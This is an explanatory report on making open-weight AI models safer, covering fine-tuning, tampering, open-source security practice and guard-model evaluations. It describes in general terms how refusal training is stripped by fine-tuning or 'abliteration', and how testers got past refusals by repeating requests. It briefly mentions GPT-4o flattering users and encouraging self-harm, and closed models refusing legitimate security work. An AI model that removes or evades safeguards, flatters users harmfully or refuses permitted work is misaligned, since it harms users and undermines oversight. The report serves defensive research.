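# Making open-source AI safer: shared safety tools, evaluations and defences for released models

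## What changes when a model's weights are released?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and they determine how it behaves. Examples include Meta's Llama models, DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss. With a closed model, the developer keeps the weights on its own servers, and people use the model through a website, an app or an API (an interface that lets one program send requests to another). The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by months, so abilities that worry people in closed models, such as finding and exploiting software flaws, tend to appear in open ones soon after.

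Researchers are looking for ways to make open-weight models harder to misuse while keeping the benefits of openness. This is difficult because developers lose most of their control over a model when they release its weights. How much control they keep depends on how they train the model and where they put its protections.

### Training and fine-tuning

A language model takes in text as a series of tokens (words or parts of words) and uses its weights to calculate a probability for every token that might come next. Before training, the weights are random and the predictions are worthless. In pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage of training, a program compares the model's prediction with the token that actually came next, adjusts the weights slightly to improve the prediction, and repeats this over an enormous body of text. According to *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 study by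 the AI company Thinking Machines, leading models have more than a trillion weights and are trained on tens of trillions of tokens.

A model learns most of what it knows during pretraining. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O’Brien and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence for this and adds that knowledge is hard to remove once it is in the weights.

A freshly pretrained model will continue almost any text, including harmful text. Developers therefore train it further on smaller sets of chosen examples so that it answers questions helpfully but declines harmful requests. Refusal training teaches it to decline, for instance by showing it many harmful requests, each followed by a refusal. This changes how the model tends to respond much more than it changes the information stored in its weights, so a model that declines to explain how to make a poison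 may still contain the explanation.

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. It adjusts the weights in small steps, as pretraining does, and anyone who has the weights can do it. A law firm might fine-tune a model on contracts, while someone else might use harmful requests paired with full answers.

It used to take a lot of hardware to fine-tune a large model, because the computer had to store extra information about every weight it was adjusting. A method called LoRA (low-rank adaptation) gets around most of that. A model's weights sit in large rectangular tables, or matrices. LoRA leaves each original matrix *W* untouched and learns a correction to add to it:

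*W′* = *W* + *γBA*

Here *B* is a tall, narrow matrix, *A* is a short, wide one, and *γ* is a fixed number that scales the correction. Because of their shapes, *B* and *A* together hold far fewer numbers than *W*. If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If *B* has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and *A* has 16 rows and 4,096 columns, together they hold about 131,000, less than 1% as many. Their product has the same shape as *W*, so the computer can add it to *W*.

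Thinking Machines tested LoRA, which trains a small set of added numbers, on Llama and Qwen models. It learned as well as full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets, and fell behind only when the dataset was too big for the added numbers to absorb. Full fine-tuning usually takes around ten times as many chips as running the model, while LoRA takes only slightly more than running it. People who can run an open-weight model can therefore often afford to fine-tune it as well, and the file they produce is small and easy to share. Changing a released model this way costs far less than developing a leading model, which takes hundreds of millions of dollars.

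### Open-weight is not the same as open-source

News reports and developers often call these models "open source", and usually that is wrong. The Open Source Initiative, a nonprofit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, has also published a definition for AI. Under it, people must be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. The developer has to release the weights, the complete code for training and running the model, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. (The data itself may stay private if the developer cannot share it, but a full description may not.)

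Most "open" releases stop at the weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, gives the example of Meta's Llama models. Meta publishes the weights and the code for running the models, but not the training code, and its licence restricts how people may use them. BLOOM, from the BigScience project, has its weights, data and code all available, and falls short of fully open only because its licence limits use. This is slightly awkward for safety, because a licence that forbids harmful uses disqualifies a model from being open source in the strict sense.

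Downloads are shifting away from fully open models. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2.2 billion downloads from Hugging Face, the largest model hub (a website where people publish and download models). The share of downloads that were of models with disclosed training data fell from 79.3% in 2022 to 39% in 2025. By then, downloads of open-weight models had overtaken those of truly open-source models for the first time. Downloads are only a rough proxy for use, but a fall that large is unlikely to be noise.

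When a developer releases a model's weights without information about its training data, outsiders mainly lose the ability to check what the model learned from. They can still test what it does, but they cannot confirm a developer's statement that it removed documents on, say, dangerous pathogens. The risks of release come almost entirely from the weights, so they apply whether or not the developer also releases the data information.

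### One request, two routes

A safeguard is any measure meant to stop a model from helping with harm. Some safeguards are in the weights, such as a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests or its lack of the knowledge needed to help with them. Others are outside the weights, in the software and the company that deliver the model: filters on inputs and outputs, monitoring of how people use the model, and bans on accounts that abuse it. The filters are often separate models, called guard models or classifiers, that label an input or output as allowed or not.

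Suppose someone asks a hosted model, meaning one that runs on its developer's servers, to write a program that breaks into a hospital's network. The developer can check the account's history. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), which describes the safeguards for its Astra model, says that accounts the company considers higher risk get a model that refuses a broader range of requests. A guard model then checks the request itself. Anthropic runs such checks on every request to Fable 5, a hosted model it released in June 2026, and visibly passes flagged requests to a different model.

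If the guard model misses the request, the main model may still decline because of its refusal training. If it starts to answer, a guard model can catch the answer before it reaches the user. If a harmful answer still gets through, the company has a record of it. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company keeps customer data from Fable for 30 days to study and counter jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. Staff can look for patterns of misuse, close the account and improve the filters. No single layer is reliable, as Anthropic acknowledges. The layers are meant to force an attacker to beat all of them, repeatedly, without anyone noticing.

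Suppose the same person downloads an open-weight model and types the same request on a private computer. There is no account or request history, and no guard model reads the request unless the person has installed one. The model may well refuse the first time, because its refusal training is in the weights, but nobody is counting attempts. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2026, describes an example from its tests of two open-weight models on hacking tasks. One of them, DeepSeek V4-Pro, occasionally refused a task, and the testers got past the refusals by repeating the request a few times.

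The person can also fine-tune the model until it stops refusing. After that, the only safeguard left is the model's lack of relevant knowledge. If it never learned how to write such a program, rephrasing the request will not help, and the person would have to train it further or supply the missing information from another source.

*Guardrails Under Test*, a commentary from CTC at West Point on terrorist misuse of AI, points out that people can also run open-weight models in the cloud through an inference provider, a company that runs models for others on its own machines. The provider can choose to filter requests and ban users, but only among its own customers, and a customer who dislikes the filters can take the same weights elsewhere.

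### What the developer gives up

Once a model's weights are released, users can switch off its external safeguards and tamper with its internal ones, and nobody can recall or patch the copies.

Switching off a filter takes almost no skill. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes external safeguards on open-weight models as ones that users can "trivially" disable. Users can also avoid labels on AI-generated content. A hosted service can add a hidden watermark to everything its model produces, but a local copy can run without that step. Guard models can't restrain a user who doesn't want a filter, but Casper and colleagues think they can still be very valuable to publish alongside the weights, because many people who build products on open models want a filter and would rather not build their own.

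Tampering means changing a model's weights or internal activity in a way that weakens its safeguards, on purpose or by accident. The usual method is fine-tuning. Another is refusal removal, often called "abliteration", which edits a model so that it no longer declines requests. Tamper resistance is how well a safeguard survives tampering while the model stays useful. Tampering is already common. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. They also argue that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards. If so, the realistic goal is to make safeguards harder to remove, and the quality of a defence depends on how much data, computing power and skill it takes to break it.

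Jailbreaks also work on closed models, and some developers let customers fine-tune a hosted model through an API. This fine-tuning can override the model's safeguards too, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint work of the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI and the model developer Z.AI. But the developer can monitor and stop fine-tuning on a hosted model, which it can't do once the weights are released.

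Hosted and open-weight models differ most in how far a developer can withdraw them. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's open-weight model, which people were downloading more than three million times a month. If testers had found the same problem in that model, OpenAI could only have published a better version and asked people to switch.

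A developer that hosts its own model can withdraw it from every user within hours, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. At 5:21pm Eastern time on June 12, 2026, after a report of a jailbreak, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to the model. Anthropic disagreed with the order but complied, and it disabled the model for everyone because it couldn't check nationality in real time. The software developer Simon Willison had a script sending the model a greeting about once a minute, and the replies stopped at 9:59pm (Willison, 2026). When the model came back on July 1, every user got a new guard model at the same time, whether they wanted it or not. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the guard model blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases.

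Once people have downloaded a model's weights, the developer can't withdraw the model or fix every copy. A model hub can take the model off its site, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts this as a significant barrier for casual malicious users. But a motivated person can find a copy saved or uploaded elsewhere. Fixes reach only the people who choose to install them, and products built on the old version keep its flaws. Because a developer can release a closed model later but can't reverse a release, it has a reason to do the testing beforehand.

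### What users and researchers gain

The features that make open-weight models hard to control are also the reasons people want them. Privacy is one example. Anthropic keeps a 30-day record of conversations as a safeguard, but this leaves a copy of customers' data on someone else's servers, and the company says the policy "carries real costs" with customers. A hospital that runs an open-weight model on its own machines doesn't send its patients' data to anyone. No one monitors the hospital for misuse either, and it is difficult to see how it could keep that privacy if someone did.

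Releasing a model's weights also makes access more stable. Businesses that relied on Fable 5 lost it within hours, for reasons unrelated to them. AISI counts it as a benefit of open-weight models that providers cannot change or withdraw them once they are in use. People can also customise open models, fine-tuning them for languages that large companies neglect or for narrow jobs such as legal drafting and medical note-taking. Groups that could never afford to train a leading model can build on one.

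Releasing weights also helps safety research. Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, often needs direct access to the weights. Casper and colleagues credit the release of DeepSeek R1 with letting independent researchers study a model close to the frontier. Outsiders can also check a developer's claims and attack the model with the same tools a real attacker would use. Most research on tamper resistance would be impossible without open weights.

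Whether these gains outweigh the risks depends on the model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, they may well do so for models that are not capable enough to be dangerous, though that depends on how much risk decision-makers will accept. The trade-off is hardest to judge for the most capable models.

### Careless users, ordinary developers and determined attackers

How much safeguards help also depends on who has the weights. Careless users run a model as they find it. They may leave out the filters because installing them is a bother, or ask for something harmful out of curiosity or anger, but most will give up if the model refuses. Many people have neither the skill nor the motive to remove safeguards, so sensible defaults do a lot of good, even if an expert could remove them in an afternoon.

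Ordinary developers can also weaken a model's safeguards without meaning to. A company that fine-tunes a model on its customer-service records, for example, can end up with one that refuses less often than the original. Tse and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on harmless, widely used datasets had this effect. These developers generally want to keep the safeguards, so, unlike attackers, they will use a free test that reveals the damage or a training method that avoids it.

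Determined attackers will work to remove a model's safeguards, but their resources vary widely. Tse and colleagues distinguish skilled developers using LoRA on a single machine, professional teams that can retrain a whole model, and actors with resources comparable to the original developer's. The largest open-weight models need so much computing power to run and fine-tune that, for now, mainly the better-resourced groups can modify them. A defence that adds a few days of work might stop a lone developer but barely slow a professional team.

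These groups are connected, however, because a professional team that strips a model's safeguards can publish the result. A user with no technical skill can then download that copy and run it like any other model, without the defaults that would have stopped them.

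## How far does the comparison with open-source software security go?

Attackers can also get open-source software, because anyone can download the code, change it and pass it on. Its developers can't recall the copies. Businesses and governments rely on it anyway. *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026), from the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts Linux and many other open-source projects, cites estimates that 76% to 99% of commercial codebases contain open-source components.

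Many companies now argue that the practices that secured open-source code can also secure open-weight models. These practices work well for the software around a model but much less well for the weights, mainly because anyone who doesn't want a patch can keep using the unpatched weights.

### How people secure open-source software

An open-source project usually has a few maintainers, who decide which changes go into the code. Because the code is public, outsiders can look for mistakes too. Someone who finds a vulnerability (a flaw that attackers can exploit) normally reports it privately to the maintainers, who prepare a fix before anyone publishes the details. This practice, called coordinated disclosure, keeps attackers from learning about the flaw while users have no defence against it.

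Serious flaws also get a public identifier (a CVE number), so that users of the software can check whether they have fixed the same flaw. Maintainers often sign the repaired version cryptographically, which lets users confirm that the file came from the holder of a particular key and that nobody has altered it since.

All of this depends on someone having the time to do it. In April 2014 researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used code library for encrypting internet connections. OpenSSL let one computer send another a short message and ask for it back. The sender stated the message's length, and the software didn't check it. An attacker who overstated the length also got back whatever came next in the server's memory, which could include passwords and encryption keys. The fix was a small check on the length.

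The Heartbleed bug had been in OpenSSL's public code for two years. According to CRN's *Heartbleed Prompts Open Source Donation From Cisco, Other Tech Giants*, OpenSSL had been receiving about $2,000 a year in donations. People can review public code, but somebody still has to do it, and hardly anyone was paying for that work.

Seventeen days after the Heartbleed disclosure, the Linux Foundation launched the Core Infrastructure Initiative to fund neglected projects. It had raised $5.4 million by the end of May, as Internet News reported in *Linux Foundation Core Infrastructure Initiative Funding Hits $5.4 Million* (2014). The fund paid for two full-time OpenSSL developers, according to OpenForum Europe's *More than a year after Heartbleed, has anything changed*. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), another Linux Foundation initiative, now builds security tools, sets out good practice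 and trains developers. In March 2026 the Linux Foundation (2026) announced a further $12.5 million for open-source security from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and others.

Funding alone doesn't protect a project whose maintainer is the attacker. XZ Utils is a set of compression tools used in most Linux distributions. According to *Timeline of the xz open source attack*, someone using the name Jia Tan gradually gained trust within the project from late 2021 and became a maintainer. In February 2024 the project released versions containing a backdoor, hidden code that could let an attacker bypass login checks on other people's machines. Przymus and Durieux (2025) describe this as an attack on the whole development process as well as the code.

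The security company Duo reported that Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered the backdoor by accident. When it became public on March 29, few distributions had adopted the new versions, and those that had were mostly using them in pre-release software. Signatures would not have helped, because a maintainer is entitled to publish releases. Open code let other people analyse the backdoor immediately once Freund was suspicious, but it was luck that he became suspicious in time.

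AI has since strained the system in a different way. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used cURL project, stopped paying rewards for reported flaws in January 2026 because of a flood of poor AI-generated reports. Then the reports improved, and maintainers received more reports of real flaws than they could handle. *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* (Poireault, 2026) reports that OpenSSL's security inbox went from about nine messages a month to roughly 70. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, called its private security list "almost entirely unmanageable" because researchers using the same AI tools kept reporting the same flaws.

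Akrites is the Linux Foundation's main answer to this. The Linux Foundation (2026) announced it in June, with founding members including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA. Akrites runs a shared team that receives vulnerability reports confidentially, works out fixes with the maintainers and coordinates disclosure. If an important project has no active maintainer, Akrites takes on the job itself. Each member lends one to ten engineers and pays a fee.

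By August, Akrites had thousands of reports, about 30% of them duplicates, and a first draft of its tools (Poireault, 2026, *Linux Foundation's Akrites to Go Live in September*). Its platform was due to start accepting automated reports in September. Akrites deals with flaws in code, so it doesn't cover models that answer requests they should decline.

### The case for treating models the same way

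On July 24, 2026, Microsoft published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an open letter that more than 200 organisations eventually signed. Three days later, the chipmaker NVIDIA launched the Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition that builds and shares open security tools for AI, with the Linux Foundation as a founding partner.

The Alliance's supporters argue that people came to trust open-source code because anyone could examine and repair it. Closed models, they say, can fail in ways that outsiders can't detect, and if everyone depends on a few of them, a single failure affects everyone. They also argue that attackers will use advanced AI in any case, so defenders need comparable models they can adapt and run on their own machines. As an example, they cite Hugging Face, which used an open-weight model to analyse a break-in in July 2026 after closed models had refused the work. They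 conclude that AI needs the practices that worked for code, such as shared tools, open standards and coordinated handling of flaws.

The Hugging Face case is good evidence that defenders benefit from having an open-weight model. It does not support the letter signatories' other suggestion, that releasing a model's weights makes that model's safeguards stronger. The signatories concede that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse".

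Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, accepts that open weights widen access and give customers more control. But he doubts that they necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, or that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He gives the example of biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence would take years to produce and distribute. He opposes a ban on open-weight models and wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

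The companies' positions match their business interests fairly closely. As Axios pointed out in *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026), NVIDIA gains from every additional model that needs chips, while Anthropic and OpenAI make money by selling access to closed models. OpenAI and Google signed the letter anyway, but neither was in the Alliance when it launched. Anthropic neither signed the letter nor joined the Alliance. The Alliance started with nearly 40 members, including Microsoft, Cisco and Hugging Face, and had more than 120 by early August.

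Everyone involved has something to sell, so the tools are better evidence than the letters. NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* lists the Safetensors file format for model weights, identity standards for AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by using other software), digitally signed patches, and a Microsoft system that uses several agents to look for exploitable bugs. Some of this work predates the Alliance. Hugging Face handed Safetensors to the PyTorch Foundation in April, and IBM and Red Hat launched Lightwell, the project behind the signed patches, in May. NVIDIA added NOOA, a research framework for making agents easier to test and trace.

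In August, members of the Open Secure AI Alliance published a draft plan for sharing reports of AI incidents. The Alliance moved under the Linux Foundation on September 2, according to Virtualization & Cloud Review's *NVIDIA-Founded Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation* (2026). The move should reassure members that didn't want NVIDIA in charge.

Most of these tools protect the software around a model. The Alliance acknowledges this and argues that security depends on the whole system. That is reasonable advice for a company deploying an agent, but it doesn't answer an objection from Gene Moody of the security firm Action1, quoted in Muncaster (2026), *NVIDIA's Open Security AI Alliance Is Missing Some Big Names*. Moody said that once a model runs on someone's own hardware, its safety controls become "just another layer of software", which the owner can remove or replace.

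### Two flaws, from discovery to repair

Roughly 70% of the websites whose server-side language is known use PHP, an open-source programming language. On October 21, 2026, its developers released fixes for two critical vulnerabilities that could, under some conditions, let an attacker run code on a server without logging in. For comparison, suppose that an open-weight model normally declines to write ransomware, but a researcher discovers that it complies when the request takes a certain form.

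OpenSSF's *The PHP Security Wake-Up Call* (2026) reports that work following a 2024 audit, funded by Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency, found early signs of the problem behind one of the PHP flaws. Engineers could then read the code and work out the cause. The researcher with the model can't do that, because the weights are billions of numbers and none of them is a rule about ransomware. The researcher has to try requests and see what comes back, which shows that one form of request works but not how many similar ones do.

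It is also harder to agree on what counts as a flaw in a model than in ordinary software. Heartbleed was clearly a mistake, but a model that explains how a piece of malware works may be helping either a criminal or a hospital's security team. Refusing to help can also be a flaw, as it was when closed models refused Hugging Face's requests.

A researcher who finds a flaw in an open model can report it privately to the developer, as they would report a PHP flaw to its maintainers. The details of a PHP flaw become less useful to attackers as users install the fix, so the secrecy can eventually end. But anyone who kept the old version of a model can use the published details years later. The developer may also be unable to say which models have the flaw. A CVE entry can list the affected versions of a library, but other people may have fine-tuned the model in hundreds of ways, and someone would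 have to test each resulting model.

A fix is harder to check in a model than in ordinary software. The PHP repair was difficult because the developers had to avoid breaking other people's extensions, but reviewers could read each proposed change before accepting it. The model's developer would probably give it more refusal training, and nobody can review the resulting change to the weights by reading it. The new version may still comply when someone rewords the request, or it may start refusing legitimate security work, so the developer has to test it again. Outsiders can't easily contribute a repair. They can fine-tune their own copy, but the developer would have to test that copy from scratch, and without the training data and code nobody else can rebuild the original.

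A developer could instead publish an updated guard model, which is quicker and doesn't change the released model's weights, but the user decides whether to run it.

The biggest difference comes when the fix is ready, although old copies are a problem for software as well. Pat Opet, JPMorganChase's security chief, wants Akrites to measure success "in patch deployment, not patch publication". In August 2025, more than a year after the XZ disclosure, researchers still found the backdoor in a dozen Debian images (ready-made software packages) on a public site, according to Xygeni's *XZ Backdoor Attack*. Debian declined to remove them, treating them as historical artefacts.

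An attacker can exploit a flaw in PHP only if somebody else is running a vulnerable copy, so every website that updates removes a target. But someone who uses a model to write ransomware can run an old copy themselves, and it works just as well after everyone else has updated.

The comparison works better when the person running the model and the attacker are different people. A bank that builds a customer-service chatbot on an open-weight model doesn't want customers to trick the chatbot into misbehaving, so the bank has the same reason to update as a website owner. Updating may be more work for the bank, because if it fine-tuned the old version, it has to repeat the fine-tuning and testing on the new one. Patches for open-weight models can still help operators like this.

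### Which practices carry over

People can't find flaws in model weights by reading them, as they can with code, and they can't patch every copy, which is already difficult with code. Several other practices do carry over, and safer file formats are the clearest success. Developers used to share weights mostly in formats based on pickle, a Python method of saving data, and opening such a file could run malicious code hidden in it. Hugging Face created Safetensors to prevent this, according to *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026). A Safetensors file holds the numbers and a short description of how they are arranged, so loading it doesn't run any code. This protects the user's computer from malicious code in the file, but the model itself can still be harmful, for example if its refusals have been removed.

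Signing also works on weights. The publisher uses a program to calculate a short fingerprint of the files, which changes if anyone alters even one weight, and signs it with a private key. A user who downloads the model can recalculate the fingerprint and check it against the signature. NVIDIA already signs agent skills, which are packaged instructions for agents, according to its *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency*. A hospital could use a signature to confirm that nobody had altered the developer's model on the way. But it couldn't use the signature to judge whether the signer is trustworthy, as XZ showed. Signing also won't deter people who want a model without safeguards, because they will accept an unsigned one.

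Provenance, the record of where something came from and who changed it, would be useful for models too. Open-source software projects generally keep a public history of changes, which investigators used to retrace what Jia Tan had done. But an open-weight release usually comes with no comparable history, and models with disclosed training data make up a shrinking share of downloads. If someone planted a backdoor in a model through its training data, outsiders with only the weights would have much less evidence to work with. With a record of which models derive from which, a company could at least check whether a newly reported flaw might affect its products.

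Shared reporting of flaws can also carry over to AI, although it is still mostly a plan there. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) notes that there is no widely adopted system for sharing AI failures in confidence. The Alliance's draft, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), would collect reports of incidents and near misses, warn affected organisations and turn repeated failures into tests and recommendations. The foundation points to aviation, where a voluntary, confidential system run by NASA lets the industry learn from safety reports.

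SAFE would cover both open and closed systems. It would be harder to run for open-weight models, because a developer often doesn't know who has downloaded a model and can't warn them all. People who misuse a model in private won't report themselves. Reports would mainly help developers to train a better next version and companies to protect products they have already built.

Agent software is ordinary code, so all open-source practices apply to it. SPIFFE and SPIRE, the identity standards that Hewlett Packard Enterprise works on, let a service verify cryptographically which program is contacting it and reject those without permission. NVIDIA's OpenShell limits what an agent can see and do. An attacker could run an agent without OpenShell, but an identity check on somebody else's server would still work, even if the attacker's model no longer refuses any request.

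Akrites helps in the same way. When maintainers fix a flaw and operators install the repair, a model stripped of its safeguards has one less flaw to exploit. This may be the most useful thing open-source security offers here, but it only helps against attacks on software. We have no comparable way to protect people against a new virus, which is why Amodei's biology example is so hard to answer.

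## What shared safety tools exist, and what can they do?

A company that runs a chatbot or a social network has to spot harmful content, decide what to do about it, act on that decision and check that the process works. Large companies built their own tools for this and mostly kept them private. Since 2025, several groups have published free tools that anyone can run. Most of these tools deal with what people post and what models write, while the Open Secure AI Alliance focuses on the security of the surrounding software.

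### Rules, review and enforcement

ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools) is a nonprofit that builds and maintains free safety software. It launched in February 2025 at the AI Action Summit in Paris and had raised more than $27 million for its first four years, according to The Manila Times (2025). Its backers include Google, OpenAI, Discord and Roblox. ROOST planned to first build tools to find, remove and report child sexual abuse material (CSAM), classifiers for other harms, and consoles for human moderators, according to Platformer's *An overdue idea for making the internet safer just got the funding*.

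ROOST's Osprey handles detection and investigation. Discord developed it for its own platform and donated the code. Osprey is a rules engine, a program that checks each event on a platform, such as a login or a post, against a list of conditions. Chang's *How Bluesky Transformed their Safety Operations with Osprey* describes a rule of about 20 lines that the social network Bluesky uses against T-shirt spam. Osprey labels an account as a spammer if it is new, comes from a country on a high-risk list and uses a known spam domain. Bluesky's analysts used to need an engineer to change a rule, but now they write their own, producing 22 a month instead of 13. Osprey also records every rule it evaluates, so a team can reconstruct an incident. Shen acknowledges in *Osprey 1.1.0* that new teams need time to learn its rule language.

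Coop, which reached version 1.0 in June 2026, handles review and enforcement. When a detection tool or a user flags a post, Coop sends it to the right queue, shows the reviewer the context, records the decision and carries it out. It can also report CSAM directly to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the US body that receives such reports. According to ROOST's *Coop 1.0*, Coop and Osprey still run separately. ROOST wants reviewers to see in Coop what Osprey has flagged, and wants their decisions to be used to improve Osprey's rules.

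Neither tool includes a policy on what a platform should allow. Khan (2025) points out in *ROOST Reminds Us Why Open Source Tools Matter* that each platform still has to write and maintain its own moderation rules, and that small organisations may lack the expertise to adapt the software. Rules engines work best with facts that a computer can look up, such as an account's age. They are much less useful for deciding whether a chatbot's reply encourages self-harm, which depends on wording and context, so platforms use guard models for this.

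### How a guard model works

Most guard models are fairly small language models fine-tuned to classify text. Meta's Llama Guard 3 comes in versions with 1 billion and 8 billion weights, and Llama Guard 4 has 12 billion.

Suppose a teenager asks a homework chatbot how to hide an eating disorder. Before the chatbot receives the message, the operator's software copies it into a template with an instruction to classify it and, usually, a list of forbidden categories. The software sends this to the guard, a language model that calculates a probability for each possible next token. Its developer has trained it to make that token a verdict, "safe" or "unsafe", often followed by the name of a category. The software can act on the more likely verdict or block any message whose probability of being unsafe is above a threshold. A lower threshold catches more harmful messages but also blocks more harmless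 ones.

If the guard flags the message, the software can refuse it or show the teenager a helpline. Otherwise the chatbot writes a reply, and the guard checks the reply in the same way.

Some content is hard to classify as safe or unsafe, so Alibaba's Qwen3Guard has a separate "controversial" label for it. The operator treats controversial content as unsafe in strict mode and as safe in loose mode (*Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, 2025).

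To build a guard with fixed categories, a developer collects thousands of examples, has people label them as safe or unsafe, and trains the model on the labels. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) notes that such a classifier is not given the policy behind the labels and has to infer it from the examples. The classifier is fast and cheap to run, but the developer has to retrain it if the policy changes.

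Fixed categories can also miss harms their developers didn't anticipate. ROOST and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, announced a partnership in June 2026 that starts with young people's mental health. ROOST's *Strengthening the Global Safety Commons* (2026) says that 72% of US teenagers use AI chatbots and that roughly one in three uses them for social and emotional interaction, a use that general-purpose filters were not designed for. Mila is developing filters that detect content encouraging self-harm or suicide and direct young users to support. ROOST has since presented Mila's lightweight suicide-prevention guard, and the partners plan to work on violent extremism and child sexual exploitation next.

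### Guards that follow a written policy

In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, an open-weight guard in two sizes, with roughly 20 billion and 120 billion weights. The operator gives it a policy in ordinary language and the content to check. The model writes out its reasoning and then a verdict. A gaming forum could use it to find posts about cheating, and if the forum later decided to allow discussion of old cheats, it would only have to edit the policy.

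OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) tests the models on applying several policies at once. An answer counted as correct only if the model got every policy right. The larger model scored 46.3% and the smaller one 43.6%, compared with 43.2% for GPT-5-thinking, a much bigger general model, and about 32% for the ordinary gpt-oss models.

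OpenAI also used ToxicChat, a public set of real queries to a chatbot, and reported F1 scores of 79.3% for the larger model and 79.9% for the smaller. The F1 score combines recall, the share of harmful items that a guard catches, with precision, the share of its flags that are right:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of high-quality examples can still beat gpt-oss-safeguard. Guards that reason are also three to four times slower than those that don't, according to *LPG* (2026). For comparison, the 8-billion-weight version of Llama Guard 3 takes about a tenth of a second per item on one high-end chip.

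For subjects such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to pick out relevant content and runs its own reasoning guard only on that. Even so, safety reasoning has used as much as 16% of total computing power in some of its recent launches. A small company can download gpt-oss-safeguard for free but may struggle to pay for running it. Smaller policy-reading models are now appearing, such as Musubi's PolicyLM, which has 1.7 billion weights and scores a text against several categories in one pass.

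### What other people's tests found

*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested whether guards can apply realistic policies. AI models wrote 1,000 conversations and three policies for each, and experts checked a sample. The easiest policies contain about 16 independent rules. The next level adds exceptions and conditions, so one rule can cancel another, and the hardest policies use invented concepts that no model could have seen in training. The guard has to name every rule the conversation breaks, usually five to seven, and no others.

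On the easiest policies, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b identified the exact set of broken rules 38.6% of the time. This fell to 2.0% on policies with exceptions and conditions, and to 0.2% on the hardest policies. GPT-5.5, the best general model overall, scored 54.0%, 35.3% and 12.9% on the same three levels. The test is severe, since a guard that spots five broken rules out of six fails it but would still block the conversation. But the mistakes matter in practice. Models often matched keywords without checking who was speaking, and treated a claim that the chatbot had quoted or denied as if the chatbot had endorsed it.

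When Zhang and colleagues gave the guard one rule at a time, along with any others that affected that rule, its rate of exact matches at the middle level rose from 2.0% to 42.3%. An operator can do the same, but the guard has to run dozens of times per conversation, and someone has to work out beforehand which rules affect each other.

*BabelSafe* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 existing guards in 13 language settings, using rules drawn from AI regulations and policy documents. It started with plain requests, then disguised the harmful ones as professional or bureaucratic enquiries, and finally added text designed to fool a guard.

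| Guard | Harmful plain requests caught | Harmless plain requests flagged | Disguised requests caught | Adversarial requests caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 94% | 27% | 72% | 43% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B | 44% | 6% | 4% | 3% |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 34% | 3% | 3% | 5% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 30% | 4% | 16% | 19% |

The comparison favours gpt-oss-safeguard, because Zhao and colleagues gave it the relevant rule with each request, while the other three had only their built-in categories. Some of the rules concern how companies should develop AI, which Llama Guard was not designed to judge. The gap mostly closed on six older multilingual test sets, where gpt-oss-safeguard-20b had an average F1 score of 0.71 and Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B had 0.69. PolyGuard-Qwen, a fixed-category guard built for many languages, scored higher than both, at 0.77. Zhao and colleagues' own guard came top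 after being trained on part of *BabelSafe*.

Guards tend to do worse in languages with less training data. *Unlocking LLM Safeguards for Low-Resource Languages via Reasoning and Alignment* (2025) reports results on 100 simple harmful prompts. The smallest Llama Guard 3 had an F1 score of 98.99 in English and 75.78 in Bengali. Because every prompt is harmful, those scores mean it caught 98 prompts in English and only 61 in Bengali. The 8-billion-weight version caught 91 in Bengali, so a larger guard can make up much of the difference.

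In *Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety* (2026), Qwen's guard matched human judges on all 50 Korean examples but only 70% of the Swahili ones. The judges read the Swahili examples in Korean translation, which may explain some of the disagreement. OpenAI tested gpt-oss-safeguard's language ability only with general-knowledge questions in a chat, so an operator in Kenya would have to test it on Swahili messages before relying on it.

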